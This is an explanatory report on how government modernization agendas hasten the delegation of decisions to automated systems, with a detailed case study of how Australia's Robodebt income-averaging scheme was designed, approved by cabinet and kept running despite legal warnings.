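# How state modernization agendas speed the delegation of authority to AI

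## How governments hand decisions to automated systems, and which checks normally apply

A modernization agenda is a government programme that makes adopting new technology in the state a goal, for the sake of savings, speed, development or prestige. Such programmes have brought computer systems into decisions that officials and judges used to make, such as who owes the state money, who receives a benefit and which tax claims should be checked again. Some of these systems have been useful for mundane work, but others have done great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an unlawful method to raise welfare debts, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits. Automated welfare systems also failed in Michigan and the Indian state of Telangana. China has put AI tools into its courts, Estonia has automated a number of routine decisions, and the United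 Arab Emirates and Albania have announced plans that would go further.

In each of these cases, the question is whether the push to modernize led governments to delegate authority faster, and with fewer checks, than they otherwise would have. Delegation means giving a system the power to make a decision, or to shape it so strongly that officials rarely depart from its output. In an automated decision, no official acts in the individual case.

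### Kinds of system and degrees of delegation

Nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have adopted AI in some form, according to the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*. These systems vary widely, and *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes by what officials, citizens and auditors can do with them. Three broader groups are enough to follow the cases.

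In a fixed-rule system, people write every rule. Estonia's land-tax statements are produced this way, and *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (Pilving and Mikiver, 2020) describes them as needing no cleverness from the computer. Robodebt was also a fixed-rule system and did little more than arithmetic. Scholars disagree about whether such systems count as AI. Anyone with access to the code can in principle read the rules, but readable rules can still harm people. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment. Such a rule may exclude women who took maternity leave, even though it never mentions sex.

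A statistical scoring system derives its rule from past records. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores a family's risk of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, using logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on old child-welfare files. An auditor can see which variables raise the score. Even experts cannot follow the logic of a more complicated model, so auditors have to run test cases through it and check the results. A scoring system is called a risk model when it estimates how likely an application is to be wrong or fraudulent.

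Language models and agents form the newest group. An outside company usually trains a language model on a vast body of general text, and an agency then adapts it to a task. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to help business owners with regulations, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agentic AI also carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Estonia is rebuilding its Bürokratt chatbot along these lines, so that it can fetch information from state databases by itself. Most government use is more modest so far. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) describes mainly tools limited to one step, such as screening or drafting, although some countries let AI handle routine cases alone.

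How much authority a government delegates to a system is separate from what kind of system it is, and a crude calculation with full authority can do far more damage than a sophisticated model that only advises. The Allegheny tool advises staff, who still decide whether to investigate a family. Some American authorities use algorithms to select restaurants for inspection, but a person judges each case. Dutch speed cameras feed a system that issues fines itself, and no official looks at a case unless the driver appeals. Real systems often combine these roles. In Pilving and Mikiver's example, a computer checks whether it can settle a tax-refund claim itself or must pass it to an official.

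### From the counter to the design office

Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the facts of a case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computerization changed this discretion in two Dutch agencies.

One agency handled student grants. Its officials once had enormous leeway. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department decided that a student he had seen arriving by car could pay his own way. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, so officials had less discretion each time. By the early 1980s they could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept, so the computer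 was in effect making decisions on which it was formally only advising. A 1986 statute then specified the assessment in such detail that staff only typed in forms, and a person considered the application only if the student objected.

The other case is speeding. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each take account of the circumstances. A reform that year moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, with fixed fines and a central collection agency. Before the reform, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, the law did not permit such reductions, and the agency had no means of making them.

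Bovens and Zouridis distinguish the older street-level bureaucracy, in which officials who meet citizens make the real choices, from the newer system-level bureaucracy. Their central claim is that discretion moves rather than disappears. Whoever turns a statute into code must settle what a vague term means, which definition of income applies and how two agencies' records fit together. These are policy choices, though they look technical. The designers of the student-finance system, for instance, built in a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court rejected.

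This is also why one design error repeats. Suppose 500 officials handle 1,000 cases each. If one of them misreads a rule, at most 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a supervisor can notice that colleagues are deciding similar cases differently. If software contains the same misreading, it can affect all 500,000 decisions from the first day, and because those decisions are consistent with one another, nothing looks out of place. Scoring systems also rely on statistical predictions, which always have some rate of error. Pilving and Mikiver point out that large volumes increase the absolute number of errors. At a rate of 1 percent, 500,000 decisions would include 5,000 errors.

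Automation can also keep officials' informal observations, such as whether an applicant came by car, from influencing decisions. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems, meaning programs that apply coded legal rules, supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Once found, a fault in code is also easier to correct than a habit shared by hundreds of officials. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes a similar point about bias in AI. The literature review *Digital discretion* finds that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones, depending largely on context.

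Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework. Laws written as if-then rules suit automation much better than laws that require an official to weigh interests, which is one reason to be careful about applying the account to courts.

### Why governments hurry

Governments often automate decisions to save money, clear backlogs, promote development or improve their international standing. These are all legitimate motives. A claimant who waits a year for a decision suffers from the delay, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that regulators already lack tools to match those of the firms they regulate. Haste becomes a problem when a government turns one of these motives into a commitment that someone must then defend.

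Projects become harder to stop or narrow once the finance ministry has counted their expected savings in the budget, because ministers must then find the money elsewhere. A lawyer who objects to the software at that stage is also objecting to the budget. The Robodebt proposal that went to cabinet included a savings figure.

Governments with backlogs tend to set public deadlines. Missing one is embarrassing, but the public usually doesn't notice shortened testing, at least for a while. The United Arab Emirates has set a public deadline for moving government work to AI agents, though its aims go beyond clearing a backlog.

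Development plans set targets for agencies, such as a number of systems in use or a share of services online. Managers then have much more reason to count systems than wrong decisions. In the United States, the executive branch has directed agencies since 2025 to accelerate AI adoption, and by spring 2026 they had reported 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. The same federal guidance requires public inventories and minimum risk-management practices, so a modernization agenda can include safeguards.

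Rankings measure a country's international standing in digital government. The best known, the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, combines scores for online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital. A country can rise in the index without anyone checking whether its automated decisions are correct.

Of the four, the saving already counted in the budget probably constrains a government most. A government can redefine a target or let a deadline slip, but a shortfall shows up in the accounts.

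### The ordinary safeguards

A safeguard is a check meant to prevent or correct wrong decisions. Countries differ in which ones they require, but a project that meets all of the usual ones meets them in roughly this order:

1. Legal basis. A statute must permit the authority to take the decision, or to take it automatically. In the continental European tradition that Bovens and Zouridis describe, the law must also supply a standard for the content of the decision.
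2. Legal advice. Lawyers examine whether the planned system fits the statute, ideally before anyone has promised savings.
3. Impact assessment. The agency sets out in writing whom the system will affect and how it could go wrong. Bovens and Zouridis proposed an early version, a review that would show in advance which policy choices the move to software involved.
4. Pilot. The agency runs the system on a limited number of cases and compares the results with what trained officials would have decided.
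5. Human review. An official with the power to change the output examines it, usually before it takes effect.
6. Reasons. The person affected learns which facts and rules led to the decision.
7. Appeal. The person can object to the agency and then go to a tribunal or court. Much turns on the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact: an appeal is far harder to win if the citizen must disprove a debt than if the state must prove it.
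8. Ombudsman or auditor. An outside body looks for patterns across complaints, or inspects the system as a whole.
9. Parliament. Members question ministers, hold inquiries, and change the law or the money.

Checking the legal basis, taking legal advice, assessing the system and piloting it can stop a bad system before it affects anyone, but these steps take time, which is scarce under a tight deadline or budget. Human review and appeal deal with one case at a time, and both developed when officials decided cases in person. A successful appeal corrects one decision but leaves the code unchanged unless someone in the agency connects it with other cases. Appeals also depend on people having the documents, time and courage to bring them. Auditors and parliaments can address the system's design, but they tend to do so after the harm has occurred.

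Bovens and Zouridis saw this mismatch in 2002 and suggested remedies aimed at the designers: supervision of agencies' software by parliament or the audit office, hardship clauses for cases the rules fit badly, and publication of the decision trees so citizens could check them.

### The rule in Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's general rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorizes the decision.

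The last exception, for automation authorized by law, matters most for public authorities. For contracts and consent, the article guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision. Where a law authorizes the automation, that law must lay down its own "suitable measures", which the article does not spell out. A parliament in a hurry can therefore authorize the automation and set the safeguards in the same bill. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

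Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes automated processing as processing without human intervention, which would exclude many systems that advise or select. Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or only gives people a right to invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) sets out this dispute and its consequences for authorities. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It also held that a score can itself count as the decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

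In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. The digital-rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first draft from the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the Article 22 change. Member states settled their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before talks could begin. The 2016 wording therefore remained in force. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for certain high-risk systems. Neither law governs what Australia, Michigan or Telangana does with its own residents.

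### What would show that modernization sped delegation

Governments were delegating decisions to computers long before any of them had an AI strategy. The Dutch student-grant agency did so over about three decades, and Bovens and Zouridis found that politicians approved the rule changes and the spending without explicitly debating whether the result was desirable. Finding a modernization programme and an automated decision in the same ministry is therefore weak evidence that the programme sped up delegation. The test is whether, without the programme, the same authority would have delegated the same decision later, more narrowly, or with more checks.

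The order of events is the easiest thing to establish. If a modernization agenda sped up the delegation, the planned saving or deadline should have been set before the choice to automate, and preferably before the legal advice too. Stronger evidence comes from records inside the project, such as a cabinet submission, email or sworn testimony in which somebody cuts a pilot short or sets advice aside and gives the saving or deadline as the reason. Such records seldom come out unless an inquiry or a court compels their release, so the evidence is skewed towards scandals, and we should expect to know much less about hurried projects that turned out fine.

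Where records are missing, comparing agencies can help. If two agencies had similar backlogs and technology, but only one had a target to meet, the difference in timing gives some idea of the target's effect. The American count of 3,611 uses does not allow this kind of comparison. It followed an order to accelerate, but without an earlier count on the same basis, we cannot tell from it whether use sped up. It also doesn't show how much authority each system holds.

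There is also a theoretical argument. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models an administration's vulnerability to strategic exploitation as

μ = μ₀(r) + η(r) · x · s

where x is the extent of AI-mediated administration, s is how far the government has codified its decisions into standard form, and r is the set of safeguards. The first term is a baseline. The second grows with x and s together, so doubling both makes it four times as large if the safeguards stay as they are. Pressure to cut costs or delay raises x, and in some conditions s as well. A government can thus become more exposed without weakening a single safeguard, simply by expanding past what its safeguards were able to handle. This is a useful account of how the damage could happen. But the link from pressure to adoption is a result within a model, and whether it held in Canberra or The Hague is a question for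 the records.

Causes other than a modernization agenda may also explain these outcomes. A harsh anti-fraud policy can ruin people with no software involved, and cheaper computing makes automation attractive even to governments without such an agenda. The desire for savings is harder to classify, because a government that wants money back from claimants could also hire more investigators. An argument that the agenda mattered must therefore link it to what the promise of automation added, such as the volume of cases or the removal of officials from them. The causal claim would be weaker if the legal shortcuts predated the programme, if manual schemes in the same department had skipped the same checks, or if a well-advertised plan had led to no transfer of authority.

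## How Robodebt calculated debts and won cabinet approval

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government tried to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. A computer divided a person's annual pay into equal fortnightly amounts, compared them with what the person had reported, and raised a debt unless the person could show the result was wrong. The scheme used no machine learning. In 2023 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded that averaging pay in this way neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act.

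The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and legislation. Their disagreement is unusually well documented, largely because of the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred. The investigators went through thousands of documents and questioned more than 40 witnesses.

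### The checks before Robodebt

Australia calculates income support each fortnight, based on the income a person earned, derived or received in that fortnight. Someone who loses a job in January can therefore receive a full benefit in February, whatever they earned before Christmas. Recipients report their earnings throughout the year, but the tax office's records showed only the annual total each employer had paid them.

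Welfare agencies had compared the two sets of records for more than 30 years, treating a mismatch as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and asked the employer for fortnightly pay details, which the department had legal power to demand. If the employer had closed or did not answer, the officer could instead spread the annual figure evenly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found few cases in which this averaging had overestimated someone's income, and few complaints, if any. According to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in the legal magazine LSJ, officers averaged income "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient".

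This was slow work. In November 2014 Human Services had about 260,000 people with mismatched records from the latest tax year, and enough staff to review roughly 30,000 of the riskiest cases. By late 2016, LSJ reports, Robodebt was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, so in a fortnight it reached more people than the officers could have reviewed in a year. The Australian Government later cited a count of 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards. The designers gained this speed by dropping the officers' inquiries, including the request to the employer, rather than by using the computer to do them faster.

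### From a year's pay to a debt

The calculation had five steps:

1. Human Services obtained from the tax office the total pay that an employer had reported for a person, along with the dates of employment.
2. It divided that total equally among the fortnights, 26 of them for a full year, and treated the result as what the person had earned in each. This is income averaging, which officials usually called "smoothing".
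3. It compared the averaged figure with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Where the averaged figure was higher, it asked the person to explain the gap or supply evidence against it.
5. If the person did not reply, or could not disprove the figure, it recalculated the benefit from the averaged income and demanded the difference.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of A$500, correctly reporting no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. (These rates are simplified.) Her annual pay is A$26,000, so averaging imputes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. On an income of A$1,000 her benefit should have been A$450 lower:

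(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450

Over 13 fortnights, the system finds an overpayment of A$5,850. Her true debt is zero.

A man also earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, but he claims the benefit during those same fortnights and reports no income. For the rest of the year he neither works nor claims. His income entitled him to no benefit, so he owes the full A$6,500. But his annual pay is also A$26,000, and he too reported zero in each fortnight on benefit, so the system would calculate the same A$5,850 debt for him. Because it uses annual pay instead of payslips, which would show when each of them worked, the system overcharges the honest woman by A$5,850 and undercharges the dishonest man by A$650.

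The example assumes that the tax record shows employment for the whole year. The design that Human Services settled on in April 2015 spread the pay over the employment dates on the record, so accurate dates would have cleared the woman. But the dates could be wrong, and even correct ones did not help a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Averaging makes a student who works through the summer and studies the rest of the year look like someone with a steady part-time job.

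Human Services had some warning of this from its own analysis. In November 2014 a project officer circulated an analysis of hypothetical debts for 2010–11, in which averaging produced an overpayment in 94 percent of cases. A December memo recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 percent. Without fortnightly pay records, the department could not tell whether nearly everyone with a mismatch owed money or the method would find a debt almost wherever officials applied it.

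### Who had to prove the debt

Officers had previously tried to establish what a person earned in a given fortnight before asking for money back. The Royal Commission listed five ways Robodebt departed from earlier practice, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group. The main one was that Human Services now treated the tax data as the primary source, although neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed how it applied. Another was that recipients had to contradict the figure or face a debt and possibly a 10 percent penalty, which would be another A$585 for the woman in the example.

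The evidence was also much harder for recipients to get than for the department, which could compel employers to answer. The first group of cases went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips that were several years old, sometimes from businesses that no longer existed. Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, told LSJ that when a government requires disadvantaged people to disprove something, many of them will be unable to.

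The designers had planned for people not to respond. Under a March 2014 discussion paper, people could telephone the department or do nothing, and if they did nothing, the department would apply the tax data. In the pilot, 60 percent did not respond, and staff used the tax data to raise debts against them.

The designers argued in their defence that averaging had always been permitted as a last resort. If an officer could average after a fruitless investigation, they reasoned, a computer could average after an unanswered letter, since the department lacked fortnightly figures either way. But the officer, unlike the computer, had asked the employer first. Emails from April and May 2015 show how the phrase "last resort" concealed this difference. A project officer seeking policy clearance wrote that using averaging "upfront" would spare third parties some red tape. The official responsible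 for means-test policy replied that she supported the process, provided people could correct the figures and averaging was "the last resort".

### The idea and the advice against it

The proposal came from officials rather than ministers. Early in 2014, the compliance branch of Human Services started looking for ways to modernize its checks. By June, Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, had drafted a plan to assess entitlements from annual tax data. He believed that the Social Security Act already allowed averaging and that only departmental policy prevented it, and he suggested using the government's deregulation agenda to change that policy. After one of the department's lawyers raised concerns about accuracy, the suggested remedy was to tell people they might have a debt without naming an amount, which Ryman thought "would appear to defeat the purpose".

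In October 2014 the two departments met to discuss measures for the next budget. Human Services then counted 866,857 uninvestigated mismatches from three tax years. At 30,000 reviews a year, clearing them would have taken about 29 years.

Two Social Services officials later testified that they found the idea laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear. They did not tell Human Services this at the time, but their department sought advice. On 7 November 2014 David Mason, a policy official, replied that averaging "does not accord with legislation", because the law assesses employment income fortnightly. He could not see how an official could validly determine such a debt, or how the department could defend it in a tribunal or court. The formal legal advice, given on 18 December, was a single sentence to the effect that a debt derived from averaging "may not be derived consistently with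 the legislative framework".

The policy branch's advice was blunt and the lawyer's was more guarded, but neither gave Human Services any reason to go ahead. Accounts of Robodebt sometimes treat the two as one piece of legal advice. Social Services did not pass on either before Christmas. In the meantime, Mark Withnell, Human Services' general manager for payment integrity, wrote that savings over four years would "likely approach $1b".

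Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December. A week later he met the head of Human Services and asked for options to protect the integrity of welfare spending, particularly against fraud. Withnell's division put the averaging scheme into the resulting brief, with an estimated saving of A$1.2 billion.

### How averaging dropped out of the cabinet paper

On 20 January 2015 Social Services told Human Services in writing that current policy and legislation did not support the proposal. Two days later Andrew Whitecross, a Social Services manager, explained on a conference call what might be acceptable. Officials could use averages to identify possible discrepancies among people who had been on benefits for the whole period, but they would still have to find out what each person had earned in the relevant fortnights. Small discrepancies would not be worth pursuing. By Whitecross's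 account, Withnell did not dispute any of this, but answered that Human Services lacked the staff to collect the evidence and that the narrower version would not save A$1.2 billion.

That afternoon, one of Ryman's colleagues drafted a request asking the Human Services lawyers directly about averaging. Ryman told her to hold it, because "we are very safe based on the policy advice we have to date". Withnell then sent his superior, Malisa Golightly, a new description of the scheme that mentioned neither averaging nor legislation.

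The wording kept changing over the next two months:

| Date in 2015 | Document | Averaging | Need for new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Draft brief for ministers | Described openly as "income smoothing" | Possible |
| 22 January | Withnell's revised description | Removed | Removed |
| 12 February | Final minute to Morrison | Not mentioned | Social Services advises that it is needed |
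| 27 February | Draft cabinet proposal, as revised | Replaced by a statement that calculations will not change | None |
| 25 March | Proposal before the cabinet committee | Not disclosed | None |

Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, authorizing Human Services to develop a package of proposals and to keep working with Social Services on any changes to policy or legislation. By then he had received a warning about the law, but no explanation of the calculation that had prompted it.

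Golightly then told Serena Wilson, her counterpart at Social Services, that Morrison wanted the scheme to go ahead without legislation. Morrison denies expressing that preference, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his denial. Wilson replied that without legislation the government could not change how it calculated income.

On 27 February Withnell met two Social Services officials and told them that a revised proposal would not use averaging. On Withnell's instructions, Ryman then deleted a sentence about distributing income equally over the period of employment. He replaced it with a statement that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed". The number of people to be checked stayed at 866,857, and the costings were still based on automatic averaging for everyone who did not respond.

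Some officials at Social Services remained uneasy. On 4 March one of its lawyers advised that at least some legislative amendments would be needed, and the next day an official asked Human Services to say so in the proposal, but it did not. On 6 March the Australian Government Solicitor, which gives legal advice across government, advised that no legislation was needed to authorize the spending. That advice did not settle whether the debts would be lawful, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks that officials may have misread it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that cabinet proposals address the two questions separately.

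The Expenditure Review Committee, the cabinet committee that decides on budget measures, considered the package on 25 March as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. For six to eight weeks before a budget, the committee meets constantly, for four to six hours at a time. Ministers worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance and gave little attention to the attached proposals. The prime minister's department had already asked for this proposal to be cut to three pages. Finance opposed the package and the prime minister's department supported it. The committee approved it on the understanding that it needed no new legislation.

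The pilot started in April, too late to inform that decision. Staff applied averaging by hand to people who did not respond, while others worked on software to automate this.

### The finding against Mark Withnell

The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Withnell had deliberately set out to mislead the cabinet committee. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he knew averaging was the essence of the scheme and intentionally misled the two officials on 27 February, and through them Social Services, about the method. It found that this was serious corrupt conduct, but was not satisfied that he meant to mislead cabinet. It thought Ryman and another colleague might have persuaded him by late February, wrongly, that existing law allowed the method.

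Withnell told the Royal Commission that Human Services had abandoned averaging before the scheme began. He later told the anti-corruption investigators that he had expected officers to use it only after a full manual investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected both accounts, mainly because Human Services could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, while the proposal was for about 867,000 interventions in three years. If Withnell's second account were true, cabinet would have approved a plan that nobody had designed or costed. In July 2015, Withnell had also edited a draft brief stating that staff were raising debts from tax data when people did not respond.

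In discussing Withnell's motive, the commission described him as tired and working for Golightly, a superior whom many witnesses called controlling and frightening. Withnell testified that Golightly had told him to insert the sentence about calculations not changing. The commission thought it more likely that she had demanded a solution and left him to devise one, and added that her orders would not have excused him. It did not refer him for prosecution, because his evidence to the commission is inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence would leave reasonable doubt.

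### What the savings and the timetable explain

The A$1.2 billion was an estimate of gross savings over four years, or about A$1,400 for each person checked. For comparison, all reviews of the payments Social Services managed had produced debts of about A$356 million in 2013–14. Social Services warned in January that the A$1.2 billion was an upper bound and recommended a lower figure. The estimate still shaped the design because it depended on checking nearly everyone in the backlog, which Human Services could do only if its officers stopped investigating individual cases.

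The department had a lawful alternative. On 23 January Withnell told Golightly that it could carry out the measure under existing arrangements, "just at a higher cost". Golightly replied that they might keep this "up our sleeve". This exchange and Withnell's answer to Whitecross the day before are the best evidence that the promised savings sped up delegation. Officials knew of a slower, narrower version with more checks, and the expected savings were a reason they did not adopt it.

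Officials had little time to reconsider the proposal. On 25 February Human Services staff learned that it was due on 2 March, fully costed and with the support of other departments, a demand that one manager called "unprecedented". The Social Services lawyer who had about two days to advise on the package complained of a "ridiculous timeframe". An email in which Social Services raised the legal question took three days to reach Ryman. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on how rushed the implementation was and how far public servants went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". But every budget measure that year faced similar deadlines, including those that didn't involve computers.

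The wider push for modernization allowed officials to present the scheme as a "digital approach" delivered through the government's online portal. They also presented it as deregulation, because recipients and employers would have to provide fewer documents. The proposal thus treated the removal of the employer check, which had protected people from false debts, as a benefit. Modernization could also have made assessments more accurate. The tax office was developing Single Touch Payroll, a system that would let the government assess each fortnight's income exactly, and Social Services wanted welfare policy to move in that direction. But Human Services did not expect the full benefits until 2018 or 2019, and the new data would not cover the old cases on which its savings depended.

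Technology explains only part of this. Morrison had asked about fraud and compliance, not digital services. The reluctance to legislate probably came from a general belief among senior officials that a bill might fail in the Senate, where the government depended on minor parties and independents. The branch had thought of automating the checks months before anyone estimated the savings, so the savings target cannot have prompted the idea. The target seems to have mattered more later, when officials had to choose between narrowing the scheme and disguising how it worked.

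By the end of 2015 the government was relying on the scheme for more money. In its mid-year budget update in December, it announced that extending the checks to two more tax years would save a further A$1.3 billion over three years. It said it would use the money to repair the budget and fund its priorities. Human Services had estimated in November that the extension would cover another 780,000 people. The software it depended on was not due until June 2016.

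## How Robodebt survived warnings until 2019, and who was held to account

The online version of Robodebt went live on 11 July 2016, and the government kept using income averaging until November 2019. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, according to a summary of its findings by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Over the next two years, recipients, journalists, tribunal members and lawyers all pointed to serious faults. None of them could order Human Services to stop, and the officials who had that power mostly avoided finding out whether the scheme was lawful.

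### Complaints and press criticism

Some of the first warnings came from inside the department. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that staff no longer had enough information to investigate a mismatch or calculate a debt properly. A year later she wrote to the department's secretary, its most senior official, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

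Public criticism grew after 6 December 2016, when Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, publicized complaints from people who had received notices. On 7 January 2017 the journalist Peter Martin explained in the *Sydney Morning Herald* how averaging produced false debts.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that the chief counsel, the department's most senior welfare lawyer and Campbell were all on leave when the criticism peaked. The acting secretary, Barry Jackson, specialised in property and procurement. Karen Harfield, who had taken over running the scheme, suggested to Malisa Golightly that they declare a major incident and check whether the original assumptions still held. By Harfield's account, Golightly reacted angrily and made clear that Harfield should do as she was told.

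Jackson kept hearing that the department had always averaged incomes, so he asked what legal authority it had to do this. Human Services had never obtained advice on the question, although the scheme had been running for 18 months. Its lawyers started work on it but found only weak arguments that averaging was lawful. Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, never advised the department's executives in writing to seek an independent opinion. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had the work stopped because she feared what the Ombudsman might learn. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that neither Campbell nor Musolino had engaged in corrupt conduct.

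Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, responded to some complaints by making the system easier to use and adding a manual step before it could calculate a debt from averaged income. From February to August 2017, the department also suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but had not completed their review. But Tudge left the method and the burden of proof unchanged, so the manual step could do little to prevent false debts. The Royal Commission accepted that he felt bound by cabinet's decision but thought he could have taken the problems to more senior ministers. It also found that he had abused his power by using individual recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

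Critics put Robodebt's error rate at 20 percent, because about 80 percent of the letters sent between July and December 2016 eventually led to a debt. The true rate was probably higher, because those debts almost certainly included false ones that people had failed to disprove. A 2014 Human Services analysis had found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

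### Tribunal decisions

In 2016 and 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal government decisions, set aside some debts based on averaging. On 8 March 2017 it held that the practice was unlawful because an averaged figure was not sufficient evidence for calculating a debt. Human Services did not appeal, which the Royal Commission treated as an admission that the tribunal was right, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

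Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted at a Royal Commission hearing that she had never read the decision (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). By 18 May 2017, Musolino had received a list of such cases that included the March decision, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. She later accepted that she had failed to set up a system to monitor the legal issues these cases raised.

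The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions on welfare. The Canberra Times, citing the Royal Commission's findings, reported that an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. The department therefore had little reason to appeal a case it had lost, because it could cancel that one debt and avoid both publicity and the risk of a more authoritative ruling against it.

In July 2017 Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, presented legal criticism of the scheme in a paper at an administrative law conference. A Human Services lawyer emailed Musolino a summary while Hanks was still speaking, and Musolino sent her own summary to Campbell that evening. Neither Musolino nor Campbell sought outside advice. Campbell's solicitors later argued that she had not chosen to ignore the criticism, because none of the responsible lawyers had proposed doing anything about it. Tudge and Christian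 Porter, the Minister for Social Services, indicated that officials should at least have considered telling them about it.

### How Social Services misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017. The inquiry was probably the best chance to end the scheme early, because it could examine the whole system and ask both departments for their legal advice.

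On 15 January, Human Services told Social Services officials, ahead of their first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff, that it averaged incomes only as a "last resort". Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that this surprised her because she had believed since 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging. The Royal Commission did not accept her testimony. It found that she had attended a March 2016 meeting where Human Services showed slides disclosing the practice.

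Wilson asked for legal advice on whether averaging was allowed as a last resort. The request went to Anne Pulford, a lawyer who had worked on the department's unfavourable 2014 advice. Pulford recalled hearing that the department needed some legal justification for the practice. On 24 January she answered yes in a short email, stressing that her advice was general and that she did not know what information the department was using. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure from the official who requested it had influenced Pulford.

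Social Services now had two conflicting pieces of advice. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked the department for any advice it had about averaging. Staff drafted a reply with both pieces attached, but the department sent only the favourable one. Wilson later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she had probably removed the other.

The omission might have gone unnoticed if Human Services had not separately given the Ombudsman the minute Scott Morrison signed in 2015, which mentioned a need for legislation. The Ombudsman's office wrote again on 24 February. On 1 March Social Services supplied both pieces of advice and explained, incorrectly, that Human Services had adjusted its proposal in 2015 to meet the legal concerns. Catherine Halbert, who worked under Wilson, had sent Wilson a draft of this explanation at 12:43 that afternoon, and Wilson replied at 3:33.

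Human Services was not much more forthcoming. One of its managers told colleagues that the Ombudsman had given them a chance to "effectively co-write the report". The department also withheld two pieces of internal legal advice that the Royal Commission thought it should have produced.

When the Ombudsman's office circulated its draft report, the secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt, wrote back that the scheme complied with the legislation. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and did not check. The final report, published in April 2017, gave his assurance substantial weight and reproduced his letter.

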